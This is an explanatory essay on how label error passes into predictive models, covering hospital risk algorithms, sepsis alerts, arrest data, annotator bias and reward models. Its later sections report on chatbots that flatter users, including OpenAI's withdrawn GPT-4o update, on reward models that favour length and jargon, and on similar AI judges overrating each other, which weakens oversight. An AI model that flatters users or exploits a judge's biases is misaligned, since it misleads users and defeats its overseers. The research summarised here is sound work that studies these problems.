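Selecting features by cluster is more useful against random label errors than systematic ones. In a small sample, some irrelevant features will match the random errors by chance, but a method that ignores the label won't favour them for that. The method could also exclude a feature that reveals a systematic error, such as an address that indicates how heavily police patrol the area, if it is unrelated to the other features in the database. But if the database also has the postcode, the school district and the nearest police station, the address will belong to a cluster, and the algorithm will probably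 keep some of these features.

This limit is consistent with the preprint's conclusion that additional predictors cannot filter out an error shared with the label. But its summary of the selection methods recommends the cluster approach for error-prone outcomes in general, without distinguishing random errors from shared ones.

Lee-St. John and colleagues also advise choosing similar predictors from different sources, so that one instrument's errors do not affect them all. This would help if the severity scores came from a single clinic that exaggerated some patients' illnesses. It would help much less with care-seeking, because a patient who avoids doctors will have few visits on record at any clinic.

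## What has been found in health and criminal justice records?

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used synthetic patient records from an audit of a commercial algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year.

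The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need, and assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider the programme for their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

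Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The two groups would have been equally ill on average at the same score if it had measured need equally well in both. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

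Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58 percent more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 compared with $7,540 a year), which may explain why cost was a poor measure of need. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a set of SCAN Health Plan slides on the study, reports that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so checking it against its own label would not have revealed the problem.

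The same instrument, insurance claims, recorded both the features and the label. The features must have reflected access to care or recorded Black patients' illnesses less completely, since otherwise the model would have predicted the same cost for equally ill patients, whatever their race. A model without past costs and demographics was later found to identify more of the sickest patients, which suggests that access to care played a part.

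The audit covered one hospital. Its main measure of health also counted only diagnosed conditions, so the true gap may have been wider than the measured one.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the cost algorithm as its example of label bias. It asks developers of hospital readmission models whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It lists the stroke model's odd predictors separately, as a fault of model design, although a better-designed model could learn them from the same labels.

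### A blood test at four in the morning

Much of a medical record reflects people's decisions as well as their illnesses. A laboratory result, for example, exists only if someone ordered the test. To measure how much these decisions reveal, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, took the records of 669,452 patients who attended two Boston hospitals in the year starting in July 2005 and checked whether each patient was still alive three years after that year ended.

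At two hospitals, merely having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For all but 22 of those 233 tests, survival was lower among patients who had the test. The exceptions included cholesterol tests, which doctors typically ordered during routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. The table shows three-year survival after a white blood cell count, which can be abnormal for many reasons, including infection and cancer treatment.

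| Comparison | Normal count | Abnormally low count | Abnormally high count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the test | 85.4 percent at 4 am | 93.0 percent at 4 pm | 91.4 percent at 4 pm |
| Day of the test | 87.8 percent on Sunday | 87.4 percent on Wednesday | 88.8 percent on Wednesday |
| Time since the previous count | 78.9 percent within a day | 97.4 percent after a year or more | 95.3 percent after a year or more |

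Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count in the afternoon, because doctors seldom order the test at that hour unless they are worried about the patient. Early-morning tests also come mostly from inpatients, but adjusting for this explained only some of the association.

The hour of the test predicts survival mainly because it reflects what the doctor who ordered it knew about the patient, so these results are not evidence of shared measurement error. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients to a federal file, and a doctor's concern about a living patient would not cause that patient to be listed there. Incomplete personal details may have prevented some matches, perhaps more often for patients with sparse records, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

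Agniel and colleagues repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, and for 56 of 70 tests, the timing of the test predicted it better than the result did. Shared error is more plausible here if readmission is used as a measure of declining health. A readmission requires the patient to come back and a doctor to admit them, and the habits that lead to frequent tests could also lead to readmissions.

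The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the comparison does not show how much timing would add to a model that already included diagnoses, medicines and dozens of test results.

### Clinicians' knowledge and label error

A test order can raise a model's measured accuracy because it reflects a clinician's knowledge, because it tracks the label's error, or both. Suppose doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 100 of 1,000 patients and order a blood lactate test for them. Of these, 20 have sepsis, as do 20 of the other 900. Sepsis is therefore nine times as common among the tested patients, so the order reflects real knowledge of who is likely to have sepsis.

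If the hospital records every case among the tested patients but only half of the cases among the others, recorded sepsis will be 18 times as common among the tested patients. A model trained on the records will learn this ratio, whereas a model trained on the true cases would learn a ratio of nine. If the doctors had chosen patients for the test at random, the true ratio would have been one and the recorded ratio two, so the test order would have been a purely spurious proxy for sepsis.

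*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which billing distorts sepsis labels. Patients with sepsis often need fluids, such as albumin or the cheaper crystalloids, which are salt solutions. Because billing codes depend partly on cost, patients who receive albumin are more likely to get a sepsis code, while only the most severe cases among those who receive crystalloids get one. The paper uses the example to warn against naive comparisons of the two treatments. A model trained to predict sepsis codes would also learn to treat albumin as a sign of sepsis, even if both groups had the same rate of the illness.

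In general, though, patients with more medical activity are sicker. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients. Removing all information about health care use from a model would therefore also remove a lot of real information about illness.

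Researchers can mistake patterns in clinical activity for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a daily pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers initially attributed to the body's internal clock. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

### How much do risk models owe to clinicians?

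In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from little more than what clinicians did. They used data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their main model used demographic details, admission information and billing charges from the first calendar day. The charges showed that staff had carried out a test or given a drug, but included no test results, vital signs or notes.

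The table compares this model with an earlier benchmark that used full medical records. The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
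| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinicians' shoulders". They want developers to beat these results before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients. A model that relies on test orders can also mislead. It may still rate a patient as high risk because a doctor ordered a test for a dangerous condition, even if the doctor has ruled the condition out after a normal result.

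The comparison is imperfect. The benchmark came from different patients at only two hospitals, and its developers tuned it for each hospital and gave it a full 24 hours of data. For a patient admitted at 11.30 pm, the charges model had only half an hour of data. On equal terms, the charges model might have come closer to the benchmark.

But the gap for deaths is larger than it looks, since the charges model put 11 percent of pairs in the wrong order and the benchmark 5 percent. Two models with similar accuracy may also use different information. For example, a full-record model could use a low blood pressure reading where the charges model uses the drug a doctor gave to raise it.

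### A sepsis model before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made a more direct test in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by evaluating one model at different points in the same hospital stays. The model, developed by the medical records software company Epic Systems, calculated a new risk score every 20 minutes, and many American hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis.

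Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
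|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79 percent | 16 percent |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20 percent | 5 percent |

Before clinicians showed any suspicion, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. When they compared orders separately, the AUROC was lowest, at 0.53, using only scores from before the blood culture order. It was 0.61 using only scores from before the order for fluids.

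The model also had less data early in a stay. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To estimate the effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 when patients met the criteria to 0.51 at the first sign of suspicion. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so earlier prediction may account for more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC.

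The scoring method could have lowered the results further, because it used only each stay's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so few of their scores counted, whereas other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances of a high score. This might help explain why the last AUROC is slightly below 0.5.

Most of the problem in this study is leakage, because the orders reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis, which was often correct. But some shared error is also possible. At least one of the four kinds of order was present in 94 percent of recorded sepsis cases. Either doctors rarely missed sepsis, or the hospital rarely recorded the cases they missed, because the criteria for sepsis depend partly on tests that a doctor has to order. Some definitions of sepsis even include variables that a model uses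 as inputs.

The recorded time of sepsis can also be misleading. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the widely used Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before the recorded onset would look early in an evaluation, but it would come three hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

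The results for Epic's model apply to the version that Michigan used until 2020, and a more recent model for children has done much better. It came from a study at five health systems, according to Northwestern University's *AI Models Predict Sepsis in Children, May Enable Preemptive Care* (2025). The researchers took children who did not meet the sepsis criteria in their first four hours in an emergency department and predicted which of them would meet the criteria in the next 48 hours.

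*Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.92. The researchers trained their models on visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on visits from 2021 and 2022, so the models remained accurate despite the pandemic's disruption. The main predictors were vital signs, oxygen saturation, signs of complex chronic illness and the urgency category that staff assign on arrival. Most of these depend less on a doctor's suspicion than antibiotic orders do.

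This is good evidence that early prediction does not have to rely on treatment orders. But clinicians may suspect sepsis before a child meets the criteria, as they did for most of the adults at Michigan. The closest comparison is therefore with the 0.62 that Epic's model achieved before patients met the criteria, rather than the 0.47 it achieved before any sign of suspicion. Even that comparison is rough, because the patients and definitions differ.

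### When clinicians' actions are legitimate inputs

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the traces of clinicians' decisions as noise. A doctor's bedside impression of a patient may show up in the database only as a blood test at an unusual hour, so discarding the time of the test would also discard that information.

A model can be useful for some purposes even if a clinician already knows what it predicts. A hospital manager who needs to know how many beds will be free on Friday can use any clinician's order that predicts how long patients will stay. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such predictions for planning, staffing, and giving patients a numerical prognosis. Agniel and colleagues write that researchers with insurance data, which often lack test results, could infer that a result was probably abnormal if the doctor soon repeated the test.

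Clinicians' actions can also be used to check other models. In an example from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, a doctor's orders after a lung scan imply that the patient is at low risk, but a model trained to read such scans predicts high risk. Either the model has misread the scan or the doctor has missed something, and both are worth investigating.

These arguments justify using clinicians' knowledge, but not predicting the label's error. The bed manager can safely use the orders because the recorded length of stay is exactly what the manager wants to predict. Someone who used the same orders to predict unmet medical need would be relying on records of care that patients had already received. The orders are also a poor guide to patients whom doctors have overlooked, since nobody ordered anything unusual for them.

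Test orders remain informative only while clinicians behave as they did in the training data. If a high score from the model prompts doctors to order more tests, an order will no longer mean that a doctor independently suspected something, and the model's accuracy may fall.

### Arrests as a measure of offending

A crime appears in arrest records only if police make an arrest, just as an illness appears in health records only if a clinician diagnoses it. Many researchers who test risk assessment tools for courts therefore count only arrests for violent offences, over which police have less discretion than over drug or traffic offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether these arrests fairly measure violent offending.

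The data cover about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, and police had recorded each person as either Black or White. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73 | 67 |
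| Forcible rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

Police arrested a larger share of White offenders than Black offenders in every category, and much of the difference came from where the offences took place. Simple assaults led to an arrest 26 percent of the time in Memphis, where 89 percent of the offenders were Black, and 54 percent of the time in the Nashville area, where 57 percent were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 percent of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

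Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low rates. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute. The data cannot distinguish these causes.

Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with regressions that adjusted for the circumstances of each incident. The odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for White offenders for robbery and 3 to 4 percent higher for assaults. But the estimates changed with the mix of incidents, and for some groups they changed sign, so no single figure describes the effect of race.

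### What this could do to a risk score

Suppose two men, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 30 percent chance of committing one simple assault after release, and victims report every assault to the police. At the arrest rates above, the man in Nashville has a 16 percent chance of arrest and the man in Memphis has an 8 percent chance. If each has committed four assaults in the past, the man in Nashville will have about two prior arrests on average, and the man in Memphis about one.

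A model trained on records from both cities would predict more arrests for the man in Nashville, although the two people are equally likely to offend. Prior arrests would bias the prediction because they share the label's error, and the address would bias it because it indicates the local arrest rate.

The type of offence can have a similar effect. About a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, compared with more than half of the aggravated assaults. If people tend to repeat the same type of offence, a tool trained on re-arrest will underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

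In the earlier example of a heavily policed neighbourhood, policing increased arrests per offence. This is most likely for drug and traffic offences, which police often discover by looking for them. In these data on violence, where a larger share of offenders were Black, forces had slightly more officers per resident but made arrests in a smaller share of incidents. A model that predicts arrests of every kind could therefore learn errors in opposite directions for different offences.

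Fogliato and colleagues did not train a risk assessment tool, so these effects on predictions are inferred from the arrest rates. A tool built for a single city would avoid differences between cities, but many places have too little data to build one. The arrest rates may also differ less than they appear to. If some police forces report only the incidents that lead to arrests, their rates will look too high. The data also include an unknown number of wrongful arrests, and most Hispanic people are recorded as White.

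### What victim reports can show

Researchers who defend violent arrests as a measure of offending often cite the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which a representative sample of American households answer questions about crimes against them. For the four types of violent crime covered by both the survey and police statistics, the racial composition of offenders, as described by victims, roughly matches that of the people arrested. Because the survey includes crimes that victims never reported to the police, this match is useful evidence against a large racial bias in violent arrests on average nationwide.

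The match and the lower arrest rates for Black offenders can both be true, and part of the explanation may be that victims differ in how often they report crimes. Most violent crimes in the data involved an offender and victim of the same race, and reporting rates are generally higher for incidents with Black victims. For example, if victims reported 50 percent of the incidents with Black offenders and 37.5 percent of those with White offenders, arrest rates of 42 and 56 percent for reported incidents would mean that 21 percent of all incidents led to an arrest in both groups. These reporting rates are invented, and the survey covers the whole country rather than 16 states.

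A national match cannot show that everyone who commits the same offence faces the same chance of arrest. The national figures could match even if arrest rates were low in Memphis and high elsewhere, or if errors for young offenders cancelled out errors for older offenders. A risk assessment tool with information about place, age and type of offence can still learn these differences.

Researchers also cannot use victim reports to check a prediction about an individual defendant, because the survey does not link offenders to their court files. A defendant without a new arrest may still have committed another offence. Arrest records probably miss many offences. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. If half of those led to an arrest, as in the data from the 16 states, police made an arrest for roughly one violent crime in five.

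Surveys of offenders about their own behaviour can be linked to individual records, as in a study that followed young offenders in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona. Other research of this kind has identified a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one, so their arrest records greatly understate their offending. But most self-reports come from young people in a few places, so applying the results to older defendants elsewhere would require further assumptions.

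## What has been found in models trained on human or AI judgments?

Labels can come from records that police and hospitals keep for their own purposes, but developers of language models more often create them by asking people or other models to judge text, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two answers is better. If some property of the text sways the judge, a model trained on those judgments can learn the resulting error, because it receives the same text.

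Suppose people compare pairs of summaries for accuracy and tend to choose the longer one when they are unsure. A model trained on their choices will learn to favor longer summaries. Length is then a spurious proxy to the extent that it predicts people's choices without predicting accuracy. Length itself is measured without error, just as a defendant's address can be correct and still be correlated with how heavily police patrol the area. A court can leave the address out of its model, but a developer cannot leave out length because it is a property of the text the model reads.

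### Labels from human annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether a model is more accurate when its input identifies who wrote each example. They used three sets of language questions in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. The model was BERT, a language model widely used at the time. The table shows its accuracy with and without a code that identified the worker.

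| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 percent | 56.4 percent |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 percent | 55.3 percent |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 percent | 84.5 percent |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. The model could often identify the most productive workers from their writing alone, except in MNLI, the largest dataset. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points when test questions came from workers who had written none of the training questions.

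New workers may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved some of a productive worker's questions from the test data to the training data. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so difficulty alone cannot explain the drop there. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI.

These results show that a model can learn an annotator's habits, but they don't show that it learned wrong labels. The workers wrote the questions and supplied the answers, and most of the answers may be right. One worker's questions may also cover similar subjects, which would help the model for a different reason.

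Maarten Sap and colleagues reported a clearer case of label error in the same year. They found that features of African American English were associated with labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" in several widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in that dialect as other tweets. When the researchers drew annotators' attention to the dialect, the annotators called fewer of the tweets offensive. Since the wording was the same, part of the original label must have come from how annotators read the dialect.

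In a 2022 study, Sap and other colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The error in the labels therefore depends partly on which annotators a developer recruits. The tweet experiment described earlier deliberately used the most biased annotators, and it showed that collecting more of their labels can widen the gap between dialects.

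### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers have annotators judge which of two answers to the same question is better, and use these judgements to train a reward model that gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

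This last step can make a modest bias conspicuous. Suppose the score equals an answer's quality plus half its length, where the two are unrelated and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. If a chatbot drafts 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score, that answer will average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.79 above it in length. Selecting by quality alone would give 1.77 for quality and no extra length.

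### Length, flattery and formatting

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward does not show that the reward is undeserved. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared versions of the same answer. A language model rewrote each answer to increase one feature, such as length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice served as the reference.

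The models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4 percent of the pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for list formatting, because people liked the lists too.

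Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On questions that expressed an opinion, these judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose the more flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority of people on about 40 percent of the pairs, so they often chose it for different questions.

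The reward models may have learned to favour these features partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for jargon. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training may amplify slight patterns in the data.

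The amplification may be smaller than it looks, because the test records only which version scored higher, not by how much. By the formula above, a score difference of 0.18 reproduces the 54.4 percent preference for jargon. If two versions of an answer differ only in jargon, a model with exactly this difference will score the jargon version higher every time, even though it has learned nothing stronger than the pattern in its training data. This small difference can still matter in use, because a chatbot can gain it on every answer by using jargon.

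If people overrate lists or flattery, a reward model that shares their error will appear correct when compared with human judgments. The low disagreement over lists therefore does not show that lists made the answers better. The tests also used only single questions in English, and flattery might have a different effect over a long conversation.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It added that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably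 made the problem worse.

OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The user trial was not an independent check on the thumbs-up ratings, because both depended on what users like at the moment they read an answer. The trial resembled a test on held-out data with the same label error as the training data.

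This is OpenAI's explanation of its own product, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The explanation is still useful evidence because OpenAI had access to the training process and was describing its own mistake.

### Judges related to the model's teacher

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to write training examples and to judge the results. Social scientists use them to annotate texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that errors in these annotations can bias later analyses even when accuracy seems high.

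A problem arises when the same model, or a closely related one, writes the training examples and judges the model trained on them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students by comparing their answers to new questions.

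Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 percent against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, which here is also 20 percent. The next table shows the score for different relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using students based on Mistral 7B and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini.

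| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Arena-Hard questions | AlpacaEval 2.0 questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 percent | 18.4 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 17.8 percent | 20.7 percent | 19.3 percent |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers to other prompts | 18.3 percent | 26.3 percent | 22.3 percent |
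| Same family and series | 10.1 percent | 7.6 percent | 8.9 percent |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.8 percent |

The second and third rows show that the preference can pass through an intermediate model with almost no weakening. Students that learned to imitate the large model's answers had an average score of 23.6 percent, compared with only 5.2 percent for students that learned from its choices between pairs of answers.

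When asked, the judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. A small classifier could, with 82 percent accuracy across the three sources, so the answers did contain recognisable traces of their source. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style. This reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralising the formatting reduced it to 9.8 percent. For Llama and Gemini, each change reduced the score less, from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent. Style and formatting therefore account for some of the preference, and the rest could reflect content or imperfect rewriting.

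The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so the leakage score measures only how far two judges differ. In the main comparison, both pairs with high scores included Gemini. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1 or 1.7 percent, depending on the student. Those two judges could still share a bias, because judges that overvalue the same features also agree about the students and score near zero.

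Public leaderboards provide only slight evidence of the same effect, because the comparison covers just three models from one family. These Vicuna models, which had learned from an OpenAI model related to GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using a judge from an unrelated company helps only if it makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard with four options per question, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 percent,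 compared with 13 percent by chance.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. But models with neither connection also agreed far more often than expected by chance, especially if both were accurate.

Errors in the answer key can produce some of this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 4 percent of four-option questions, and two models make their mistakes independently. If each model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, the two will give the same answer on 41 percent of the questions that both appear to get wrong. If each answers 90 percent correctly, that figure rises to 76 percent, because most of the errors they appear to share are right answers that the key marks as wrong. A faulty key would therefore make the errors of accurate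 models look more alike than they are. It probably does not fully explain the 60 percent average, because less accurate models are much less affected.

Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people who studied from different books may both fall for the same trick question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But the same human rating enters both errors, much as the same skull length entered both of Pearson's indices. Even if the two models' ratings and the human's deviated from the true fit independently and with equal variance,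 the correlation would be 0.5. The excess over 0.5 better indicates what the models have in common, although the right baseline depends on how accurate the human ratings were.

When one model marks another's answers, it marks their shared errors as correct. Suppose the judge answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 percent correctly, missing every question that the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions they both miss, the judge will give the weaker model a score of 60 + 12 = 72 percent. At the same rate of matching errors, a stronger model that answers 90 percent correctly, and misses only questions that the judge also misses, would get 80 + 6 = 86 percent. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the Stanford leaderboard, where each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own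 company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. If *c* is how often two models agree and *c*₀ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree, the measure is

(*c* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀)

Two independent models that each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on 52 percent of them. Both would be right on 49 percent and choose the same wrong answer on 3 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

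Nine judges then assessed open-ended answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Adjusted for the model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated a much smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a large Llama model as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

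The adjustment is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked written answers. A model may not be equally good at both. Still, the correlation was positive for all nine judges, and a shared error directly explains why a judge would accept a similar model's wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much more capable ones. If the trend has continued, replacing an older judge with a newer one may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing models.

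### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose two judges each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are the right answer equally often. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time.

If the second judge is also wrong on 60 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 12 percent of all questions and right on 72 percent. They are then right 86 percent of the time when they agree, so their agreement raises confidence only from 80 to 86 percent. Their errors correlate at 0.5, so by the formula for Pearson's observers, adding more judges of the same kind could never reduce the variance of their average error by more than half.

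Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but 20 rejections from related models are much weaker evidence of this than 20 independent rejections.

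### How far do strong models copy a weak supervisor?

A model that is more capable than the judge labeling its training data may learn the judge's errors or answer correctly despite them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models as judges. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

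They reported the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered. For example, the small supervisor might be 60 percent accurate, and the larger model 80 percent accurate after training on correct labels. If the larger model is 70 percent accurate after training on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap. A score of zero means the larger model is no better than its supervisor.

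When GPT-4 learned standard language tasks from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT, models trained by weaker supervisors usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. They improved on their supervisors least on this task, which is the closest to the human judgements discussed above.

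The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels rose and then fell. The fall began before the student had seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorising examples through repetition. It most likely learned the task first and then the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on this task and about 15 more on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

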